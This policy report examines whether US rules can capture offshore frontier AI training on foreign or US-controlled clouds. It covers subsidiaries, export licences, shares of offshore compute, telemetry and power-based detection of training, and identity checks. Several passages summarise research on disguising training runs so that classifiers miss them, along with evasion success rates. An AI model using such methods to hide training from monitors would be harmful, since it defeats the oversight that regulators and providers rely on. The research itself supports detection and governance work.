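Suppose the developer from Jakarta moves its planned run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to a data centre outside the United States, where it rents 120,000 H100s for 60 days, and a developer from Shanghai wants to do the same. The table shows what the US government would learn without making a special demand for records. The table is based on the assumptions that the data centre needs new chips and that the 2024 proposal would have used Biden's interim threshold.

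| Data centre | 2024 proposal, either developer | Now, Jakarta developer | Now, Shanghai developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company's own region in Germany | Who the customer is, and the run's size and dates | Nothing | The customer and the planned capacity, if the company applies for a licence |
| American company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Probably nothing | Reports on the chips, which may not name the developer | The same as in Germany, plus any reports on the chips |
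| American company leasing space in the Emirates | The same as in Germany, if the American company sells the service itself | Whatever BIS requires when it licenses the chips | The same, with a review of the customer |
| Malaysian-owned cloud with American chips | Nothing, unless it resells an American service | Whatever BIS requires when it licenses the chips | The same, with a review of the customer |

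A cloud region in Germany is the easiest case for the 2024 proposal, provided that the American company runs it as a branch and signs the contracts. The report would not have shown that the chips were in Germany, so Commerce would have had to ask. The company's yearly certification, which had to describe its services and customers in foreign countries, would have given Commerce some idea of where to look.

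Today the American company can send chips to its German region without a licence, as long as it does not know of a large customer from China or another listed place. Nobody has to report the developer from Jakarta. Investigators who already suspect that developer can use the CLOUD Act to demand the American company's records, but they have to know whom to ask about.

Under the 2024 proposal, the parent of the Malaysian subsidiary would have had to pass on a report about either developer only if the subsidiary counted as a reseller. The November rule gives BIS a little more information, because the subsidiary's exemption from the destination licence depends on reports to BIS. If BIS requires those reports to name large cloud customers, it will learn about the Jakarta developer. If they cover only chips and buyers, it will learn only that the subsidiary has 120,000 more H100s.

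The exemption does not cover service to the Shanghai developer. The subsidiary would either apply to BIS before the training run started or turn the developer away.

**Leased space in the Gulf.** If an American cloud company installed its chips in a building on an Emirati company's campus, the 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company, but not its landlord, to report a training run there. If the cloud company sold the service through an Emirati subsidiary, its position would have been much the same as in Malaysia.

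The answer is less clear if the Emirati partner also owns the chips and the American company only operates them. The draft's identification duty applied to US providers "of US IaaS products", and this service might not be one, because the chips are neither owned by an American nor operated in the United States. BIS did not explain whether "owned" referred to the chips or to the service as a whole. The reporting duty applied to any US person who offered any IaaS product, so the American operator might have had to report on a customer whose identity the draft did not require it to check.

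BIS now has more control over this site than over the German one, because advanced chips for the Emirates need a licence whoever the customers are. The exemption for American companies covers the five countries named in the November rule, which do not include the Emirates. BIS could require the applicant to name its large customers and to report new ones later. Licence terms are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often it does this. Once the chips are in place, BIS can enforce such a condition mainly by threatening to impose penalties or refuse later shipments.

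The 2024 proposal would not have applied to the Malaysian-owned cloud company's own service, since using Nvidia chips does not make a service American-owned. Today the company needs a licence to receive new chips. It needs another to provide the Shanghai developer with more than the threshold amount of computing power from chips it already has.

BIS may therefore have a better chance to question the Malaysian-owned company than its American-owned neighbour, because it can ask who will use the new chips before it licenses them, while the American subsidiary can rely on an exemption. However, the Malaysian company has no American parent from which US investigators could later demand its records. If the company were Norwegian and had no Chinese customers, it could buy the chips without a licence and rent them all to the developer from Jakarta without telling the US government.

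These answers change if the data centre already has enough chips, because there is then no new shipment to license or report. Under the November rule, no one would have to tell BIS about the developer from Jakarta in any of the four places, unless a condition of an earlier licence required it. The rule would still require a licence for the developer from Shanghai.

### What would settle the question

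BIS could remove most of the doubt with a rule that explicitly covers subsidiaries. The rule could require an American parent to report large training runs on any cloud it owns or controls. The duty would then fall on a US person, and the parent would have to get the facts from its subsidiary. Congress took a similar approach to Iran in 2012, when it extended sanctions to foreign companies that Americans own or control and made the American parent liable for civil penalties. Before BIS could issue such a rule for cloud reports, the president would probably have to issue a new order, because Trump's 2021 order covers only providers that are US persons themselves and Biden's instruction to collect training reports is no longer in force.

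BIS could make a smaller change more quickly by revising the November rule so that the reports tied to American companies' exemption must name every customer, of any nationality, that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. BIS would then know who was using the subsidiary's new chips in Malaysia, but the change would not cover Germany, where the American company needs no exemption.

An American court could decide what "owned by any United States person" means, or whether a subsidiary can be its parent's reseller. It would normally do so only if BIS issued a final rule with those words and a company challenged the rule or a penalty under it.

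Even then, a foreign court might disagree. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. A court in The Hague held that the United States had no authority over Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, and ordered it to deliver the equipment it had sold. A duty that binds only the American parent would be less open to that objection. But if a German court barred the subsidiary from handing over a customer's details, the parent might have little to report.

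## How much offshore training capacity US-controlled clouds hold

American companies probably run about half of the AI computing power outside the United States and China, but nobody has counted it directly, and the share could be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The share matters because even a rule that explicitly covered these companies' foreign subsidiaries would tell the US government little if other companies ran most of the data centres abroad.

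### How much computing power is offshore

In October 2026, the independent research group Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 went to the United States. About 10 percent went to China, counting the chips it makes itself, and about 18 percent went to the rest of the world. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records and on the fact that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

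Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large data centres in operation or under construction. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. These figures imply a rough world total of 44 million H100s, of which the 18 percent outside the United States and China would be about 8 million. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second.

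A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations requires 32,000 H100s, so 8 million H100s could in theory carry out 250 such runs at once. The real number is far smaller, because most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI.

Some of the 8 million may no longer be where customs officers recorded them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the customs figures still count all of those chips in the countries they passed through, the offshore total is about 9 percent too high on the median estimate.

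### Why ownership figures don't settle the question

A data centre can have a local owner, an American operator and a tenant from a third country. Normally only the company that rents out the chips has the tenant's account records, but the best figures show who owns the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, and checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It attributes the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies.

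These figures don't show where the chips are. If the five American companies own 71 percent and Chinese companies about 10, everyone else owns about 19 percent, slightly more than the 18 percent located offshore. The five companies could therefore own almost none of the offshore chips, if everyone else kept theirs abroad, or all of them, if everyone else kept theirs in the United States. Neither extreme is realistic, since large owners such as xAI and CoreWeave have big American sites and the five companies often build abroad. A more precise answer requires data on individual sites.

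The company that owns the chips is also not always the one that serves the customer. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, and rents it out to its own customers. In September 2025, for example, it agreed to rent capacity in Narvik, Norway, from the British neocloud Nscale and its Norwegian partner Aker. If Microsoft rents those chips to a developer, the developer's account is with an American company even though a European one owns the hardware.

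### Who operates data centres abroad

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the only broad count of operators, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched 193 countries for projects and found 775 in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

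| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Domestic, outside China | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Other foreign | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

The American share of investment in AI projects is between 56 and 81 percent, depending on who runs the projects with no identified operator. If those projects resemble the rest, the share is about 75 percent. The American share is lower by number of projects, at 27 percent, because American companies tend to run the more expensive ones. IFP also says American companies account for more than half of investment in AI data centres abroad and operate over a quarter of them. Those numbers are so close to Richardson and colleagues' that they probably come from the same data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

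The survey may overstate how many customer records American companies hold. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, and their list includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power. Such a company knows which firm installed the servers but not who rents time on them. The survey also includes planned projects, some of which may never open. IFP mentions a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that has reportedly stalled.

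The survey's age is a bigger problem, because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chips sold in the past two years make up about 84 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Most of today's capacity is therefore in the survey only if companies had announced it before data collection ended.

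Newer sales figures suggest that the American share may be lower. Around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for investments that foreign governments support to further their national interests. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the AI computing power sold that year, sovereign projects received about 10 percent of the world's new computing power, more than half of the 18 percent that goes offshore. If local companies ran all of those projects, American companies would run less than 45 percent of offshore capacity, and perhaps only a third after subtracting other local clouds. But American companies run some sovereign projects, so about half still seems the most reasonable estimate.

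### Two sites and their customer records

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42 would know how much electricity the site uses. If Oracle rents the chips to OpenAI, Oracle has the account records and knows how many chip-hours OpenAI uses. The 2024 proposal would not have required a report on OpenAI's runs there, because OpenAI is an American customer. If G42 kept part of the site and rented it to an Indian developer, G42 would have that developer's records and might have no reason to share them with Oracle.

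The Malaysian group YTL runs its own AI cloud on Nvidia chips at a campus in the state of Johor. YTL has the account records of customers who rent those chips, and no American company can report those customers. YTL also leases data-centre space on the campus to Sea, a Singaporean internet company that uses its own servers. If Sea trained a model on those servers, YTL would know only their power use and the name on the lease.

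American cloud companies and local firms both have data centres in Malaysia. A satellite image or a list of chip imports could show two sites of the same size without showing which one belongs to a US-controlled cloud.

### Training that a duty on US clouds would miss

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it. Mistral, for example, announced in June 2025 that it would equip a site near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. Even if each system contains only one processor, together they would match the computing power of more than 40,000 H100s, enough to exceed 10²⁶ operations in about 70 days. In the United States, xAI owned most of the computing power it used before SpaceX bought the company, and Epoch AI presumes that Google's and Meta's AI divisions mostly use their parent companies' chips. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all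 of their computing power, although both were reportedly interested in investing in their own.

Locally owned AI clouds are probably the largest gap. Besides YTL and Nscale, they include Amsterdam-based Nebius. Richardson and colleagues also found projects worth more than $10 billion with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

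Epoch AI finds that companies, rather than governments, appear to own most of the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign". The main exceptions are public supercomputers. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months if it did nothing else. The research centre that runs it decides who may use it, so it knows who the users are.

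Clouds that use Chinese chips are still a small gap in US control of offshore training capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch has also found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. In Richardson and colleagues' survey, Chinese companies operating abroad accounted for 1 percent of all investment and almost none of the investment in AI projects.

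All these figures make it easy to overlook Chinese customers of foreign clouds. Epoch AI leaves the offshore capacity they rent out of its estimates of China's computing power and attributes it to the cloud company. If all 670,000 rented H100s in King's lower estimate were offshore, they would make up about 8 percent of the offshore total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of who uses computing power, but only for five leading developers, so an unknown customer in Johor would not appear in them.

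### Other ways to find out about training

The US government has other sources of information about data centres that American companies don't run, but most are more useful for locating chips than for learning how the chips are used.

| Source | Site | User | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and customs records | The country, sometimes the buyer's address | The buyer, but rarely its tenants | No |
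| Location checks on chips | Approximate position | No | No |
| Satellite images and power data | Position and approximate size | No | At most a hint |
| Developer's own report | Only if the rules require it | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud provider's report | Known to the provider | Yes | Estimated size and dates |

An export licence shows that BIS allowed a shipment, not that it took place. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 that BIS had marked "Approved, not shipped". Customs records track the movement of goods more closely, but they depend on what traders declare. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to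 China. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which shipments contained restricted chips.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. She also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. Combining records in this way can show who ultimately owns a data centre. It is much less likely to identify a customer who rents the chips for three months, because renting creates no customs record.

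The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. One way is for a server in a known place to send the chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip installed in Johor has not been moved to China. The check would help against smuggling, but it would not show what the chip is being used for or by whom, so it could not detect a customer in Shanghai training a frontier model on it remotely.

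Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images and estimate their power use from the cooling equipment outside. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A cluster of 32,000 H100s therefore needs about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 200 megawatts planned for Abu Dhabi would power about 140,000 H100s, but the same building could hold considerably more computing power with newer chips, which perform more operations per watt.

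Public lists of data centres are far from complete. The large data centres in Epoch AI's July count made up only 27 percent of deployed capacity, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. A 45-megawatt site in Thailand is less likely to be listed than a gigawatt site in Texas.

Electricity data might also hint at training. When thousands of chips train one model, they tend to alternate in unison between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls rapidly. The local utility could detect these swings, but a satellite couldn't, and operators often smooth them out to protect the grid. Even a clear pattern would not show which customer was using the chips.

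An honest report from the developer would be the most informative source. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when training of a general-purpose model meant for the European market passes 10²⁵ operations, wherever the training takes place. This requirement also covers developers who own their chips. But the notice goes to the Commission rather than the US government, and a developer that doesn't plan to sell in Europe doesn't have to send one.

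Voluntary disclosures can also be useful. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the company's computing power. But a developer that wants to hide a training run won't publish such figures.

### How much a US reporting duty would cover

If American companies run about half of offshore capacity, their offshore share is about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power. Adding the 72 percent located in the United States brings the total to about 81 percent. Richardson and colleagues reached almost the same figure, 80 percent for AI data centres, but they assumed that only 54 percent of the world's capacity was in the United States. American operators abroad contributed 26 points of their total, compared with only 9 or 10 points under the newer location figures.

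The 81 percent is the most that a duty covering both parent companies and their subsidiaries could reach. Meta and Google use much of their computing power themselves, and a duty to report foreign customers doesn't apply to those chips. The 2024 proposal would have covered even less because it left out foreign subsidiaries. It is unclear how much less, because no public figures show how much offshore capacity American companies sell through subsidiaries.

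The American share of the world total is growing. In the first half of 2026, 78 percent of new AI computing power went to the United States, according to 何. If China's share stayed at about 10 percent, only about 12 percent went elsewhere. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted in September that the United States would have 80 percent of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). Offshore capacity can still grow quickly. If total sales rise 2.5-fold in a year while the offshore share falls by a third, the amount of new computing power offshore rises by about two-thirds.

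The growth of locally run AI clouds would change the US-controlled share of offshore capacity more than any other trend. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's data-centre sales grew fastest among customers other than the five large American companies, although many of those customers are American too. At the current growth rate, one year's sales make up about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If American companies ran only 30 percent of the offshore capacity added in the next year, their share of all offshore capacity would therefore fall from 50 to 38 percent by the end of that year.

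The November 2026 rule may instead favour US-controlled clouds in Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries it names. American cloud companies that meet the reporting conditions can get chips there without a destination licence, while a local competitor such as YTL has to apply for one. If BIS grants few of those licences, US-controlled clouds will own more of the region's new capacity.

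## Whether a provider can recognise a reportable training run

A cloud provider can easily spot a customer that has rented enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. It often can't tell whether the customer carried out such a run, because the customer could also use the same chips to train many smaller models or answer users' questions. The effectiveness of a reporting duty, even one that covered every US-controlled cloud, would depend on how well providers can distinguish these uses without reading customers' code or data.

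### What a provider sees

Cloud companies already record a lot about how customers use their machines, for billing and to keep the machines running. The table lists the main kinds of information, based largely on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | What the provider can learn | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved, hours used and the bill | The most computing the customer could have done | Few, because customers can hardly falsify these records |
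| Network layout | Which chips could have worked on the same run | Connected chips may still be doing separate jobs |
| Data traffic | Which machines are working together, and whether machines elsewhere are taking part | Encryption hides the content, but not the amount, timing or destination |
| Power draw | How hard the machines are working, and often whether they are training | Power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done |
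| Readings from the chips, such as utilisation and memory use | The share of peak speed achieved, and often the kind of work | Only some providers collect them, and they may lack access on bare-metal servers |
| Code and training data | What the customer is training | Providers normally can't inspect them |

On many rented machines, the provider runs its own software underneath the customer's. A customer that rents a "bare-metal" server gets the whole machine and installs its own operating system, so the provider may have no software there to take readings from the chips. But the provider still runs the network and power supply and bills the customer. Confidential computing hides the customer's work from the provider, but not how much power the customer uses or what it is billed.

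With readings from the chips, the provider can measure the share of peak speed that the customer achieved instead of assuming it. The resulting estimate of a run's size is still an upper limit, because some of the operations may not have been part of the run.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations in the accounts

An H100 has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a customer achieves 40 percent of that, a run at the threshold takes:

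**10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours**

The run costs the customer about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It takes about 29 days on a cluster just fast enough to meet Biden's interim definition.

The cost depends on how efficiently the customer uses the chips. The same run costs about $280 million at 20 percent of peak performance and about $93 million at 60 percent. A developer that trains mostly in 8 bits could reach the threshold for roughly half the money, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones and the order counted both alike. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives the example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak, but that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 chips would reach the threshold under the same conditions.

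Under any of these assumptions, the customer is one of the provider's largest and needs a fast network that few other customers want, so the provider could not plausibly claim to have overlooked such a customer.

The accounts are more useful for ruling customers out. If a customer has used only 5 million H100-hours, it can't have performed 10²⁶ operations on that provider's machines, whatever it was doing. A provider can therefore rule out nearly all its customers without monitoring their work, and concentrate on the few that remain.

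### Telling training from answering users

A company running a popular chatbot may rent as many chips as a company training a model. Providers can often tell the two apart because training uses chips in a distinctive pattern over time.

When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. On a large cluster this cycle often repeats about once a second, causing regular swings in power use that a local utility could also detect.

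Training also tends to keep the chips busy for longer. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that data centres cause, reports that training typically holds thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, while the load from users' requests varies randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare because the chips' peaks coincided, while serving users left about 21 percent. A training cluster also exchanges little data with the internet during a run, whereas a chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day.

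### Experiments on recognising training

In older experiments, software classified computing jobs fairly well from such signals. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes one in which classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were probably more uniform than real customers' jobs.

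Three studies from 2026 test the question that matters for a reporting duty, which is whether a machine is training a model at all.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, answering queries and tasks such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at identifying whether a chip was being used for training. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. It was at least 99.4 percent accurate on each chip model that was not in its training data.

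Rahman and Tajdari then tried to disguise training as other work. The classifier still detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips. It detected between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases, where the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a method new to the current version.

These results are relevant to cloud providers because one situation the researchers had in mind was a customer hiding training from its provider. But their largest test used eight chips, while a run of 10²⁶ operations uses tens of thousands. The method also requires trustworthy readings. A provider that controls the machine's underlying software can take them itself, but on a bare-metal server it might have to rely on software that the customer could alter.

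An outside sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models new to it. It identified training largely from the parameter update, when the chip briefly draws noticeably less power.

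Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, and an additional test raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would add at least $50 million to the cost of a $140 million run. However, the experiment used a single chip, and putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would be a major undertaking.

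*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from the repeating pattern it creates in a whole site's power use. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. It could help a company that owns the building but doesn't operate the chips and has little other information about how they are used.

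A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five minutes means about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training job. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a day, which cut false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. With the most effective disguise they tried, 13 percent of day-long runs escaped detection, but in a small experiment the disguise nearly doubled the computing power needed to train an equally good model.

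The main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, because data centre operators keep real measurements confidential. Their simulation of ordinary chatbot traffic has not been compared with real traffic. The method also reacts to other work with a regular cycle, and it can't measure how large a run is.

A classifier alone can't distinguish a training run above 10²⁶ operations from a student's project, so the provider has to combine it with account records. If the classifier indicates that 40,000 chips have been training for 80 days, and the data traffic indicates that they are working together, the provider has good evidence of a run above that size.

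False flags matter more when few customers are carrying out reportable runs. Suppose a provider has 100 large customers, two of which are carrying out such runs. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, it will report about three innocent customers along with the two it should. It could avoid most of these mistakes by watching a customer for several days and asking it about the activity before filing a report. Doing this for the largest customers would take little work.

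### Further training of an existing model

Developers increasingly improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They may fine-tune it or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning is hard for a provider to recognise because the chips spend much of their time producing answers, as they do when serving users. None of the three experiments has a separate category for reinforcement learning in its main results, so it is unclear how well their methods would detect it.

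It was also legally unclear which operations counted. BIS's definition of training covered both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but BIS suggested that its technical conditions might depend on the computing power used to "pre-train" the model, meaning the initial training that comes before either. If so, a foreign customer that spent a week on 100 chips fine-tuning a published model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might have triggered a report, while one that used 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning on a small model might not have.

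The provider could not find the answer in its own records in either case, because it would have to know which model the customer started with. Another company may have trained that model years earlier.

### Several projects on one reservation

A developer with a long contract rarely uses all its chips for one run. Suppose it rents 50,000 H100s for a year and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed. It passes 10²⁶ operations after 58 days and reaches about 6 × 10²⁶ by the end of the year. The developer could have used a sixth of that total to train one model, or all of it to train 20 models with 3 × 10²⁵ operations each, none of which would be reportable.

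The provider can narrow down which machines are working on the same training run by looking at which ones exchange data. Chips on the same run have to exchange results constantly, while chips on separate projects have little reason to. But a developer may stop training, change something and start again a week later on different machines. Whether that is one run or two depends on whether training restarted from the saved parameters, and the provider can't see whether it did.

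### Runs spread over several sites

Rahman finds that developers can now train large models across separate sites, although they lose some efficiency. A provider that owns all the sites can add up the chip-hours and will notice heavy, regular traffic between them. If the sites belong to different companies, each company sees only its own part of the run, and perhaps data going to an address it doesn't recognise.

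Even a provider that recognised such a run might not have had to report it, because the White House's interim definition covered only clusters in a single data centre. A new rule would have to drop that condition.

### Why a fixed threshold becomes outdated

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters that someone monitors and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Better training methods undermine the second condition because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

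A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss some of the best-known models. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-5. A foreign company that had trained either model on American chips would have stayed below the threshold.

At Egan's rate of one halving every eight months, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations would now achieve what took 10²⁶ in October 2023. The figure would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ if the requirement halved every year, and about 1.4 × 10²⁴ if it halved every six months.

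DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. V3 still scored higher than the original GPT-4 on common tests. This is consistent with the computation needed for a given level of performance halving in about eight months or less, though a comparison of two models can't establish a general trend.

BIS could lower the threshold, but smaller runs are much harder to notice. A run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A customer could complete it in two months on 2,000 chips. Many companies rent that many chips for ordinary purposes, so the provider would have to rely much more on distinguishing training from other work.

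A fixed threshold covers more models every year because the largest developers keep using more computing power. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that only two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by April 2025, while about 30 had been trained with more than 10²⁵. They projected how much computing power the world would use for AI and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. Their median forecast was 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 and 81 (90 percent range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

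These are forecasts rather than counts. They include American developers and companies that train on their own chips, so the number of foreign customers' runs that cloud providers would have to report must be much smaller. They also leave out models that developers never release, which a provider would still have to report.

A government could instead set the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of that run, so the number of reports would stay manageable. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew. If the largest run reached 10²⁸ operations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer be reportable, although it would be no less dangerous.

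*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses another measure, "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. It would fit the purpose better, but a cloud provider couldn't calculate it without knowing the customer's methods, which are often trade secrets. The paper suggests using computing thresholds mainly as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, which is also the most realistic use for a provider.

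### Declarations, capacity reports and technical proof

To make up for what providers can't see, a rule could require customers to declare what they are doing, require providers to report large amounts of rented capacity whatever the customer does with it, or require technical proof of the work.

**Customer declarations.** *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how a provider could check what customers say they are using a cluster for. The provider would list the types of cluster it offers that are large enough for frontier training and collect sample data from different jobs on each. Customers wanting one of these clusters would have to pass an identity check and declare its purpose. The provider would then run an automatic classifier on the customer's work and investigate if the result was uncertain or didn't match the declaration.

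A customer's declaration can supply facts that no sensor can, such as which model the customer started with, how it divided its chips among projects and whether it is also using another provider. The customer can lie, but the government could then punish it for making a false statement. A lie about work on another provider's machines would be the least likely to be caught.

BIS could require cloud providers to report customers based on the computing capacity they can access, much as Biden's order required reports from owners of very large clusters. A provider might have to report every foreign customer with access to more than 30,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, in any 90-day period. That is roughly the capacity needed for 10²⁶ operations. BIS's November 2026 rule already uses a capacity limit, but at 12 million TPP it is about 40 times lower.

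As soon as it signed the contract, the provider would know whether it had to report, and it wouldn't need to monitor the customer's work. The government could also add up several providers' reports about the same customer if the customer used the same name with each provider or the providers identified its owners correctly.

However, many capacity reports would concern companies that only run models for users, and the government would have to ask each customer what it was training. The capacity limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. Providers would still be disclosing customer records, so capacity reports could face the same objection under the Stored Communications Act as reports on training runs.

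Confidential computing may eventually let a customer prove facts about its work without revealing the rest. A protected area of the chip, which Nvidia's H100 has, would record what it ran and sign the record, and the provider or a regulator could check the signature. But in 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* found that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than on auditing finished models.

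Rahman and Tajdari set out what would make readings trustworthy if the operator of the machines might cheat. The chip must report its readings in a form the operator can't alter, and it must sign them so that nobody can replace them with old ones. The monitoring program also has to be protected. These requirements matter most when a regulator doesn't trust the cloud company; otherwise, the company's own measurements may be enough.

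The table compares how the three remedies would deal with the difficult cases.

| Difficult case | Customer declarations | Capacity reports | Technical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or serving users | The customer says which, and the provider can check | The government has to ask | Could show which |
| Further training of an existing model | The customer names the original model | The government has to ask | Covers earlier training only if those chips also kept a record |
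| Several projects on one reservation | The customer lists them | The report gives only the total | Could separate them |
| One run over several providers | Depends on the customer's honesty | The government can add up the reports | Works only if every provider takes part |
| Ready for use | Yes | Yes | Not yet at this scale |

Declarations and capacity reports work best together. If the developer from Jakarta rented 120,000 H100s for 60 days, its provider would report the contract at once and ask what the chips were for. If the developer said they were to run a chatbot, the provider would expect a steady flow of questions from the internet and power use that varied with demand. Weeks of near-constant power use with hardly any outside traffic would give the provider good reason to ask again before the run ended.

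## Whether identity checks find who stands behind an account

A provider can measure how much computing power an account uses, but it learns who controls the account mainly from documents the customer supplies. Even accurate documents can omit the company behind the account if the provider is required to look for a different kind of owner.

### From the account holder to the ultimate parent

The account holder is the company that signs the contract, and its shareholders are often companies with shareholders of their own. Under the 2024 proposed rule, a provider would have followed this chain to the beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25 percent of the customer or have substantial control of it. The test under § 744.24 is where the customer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain, have their headquarters.

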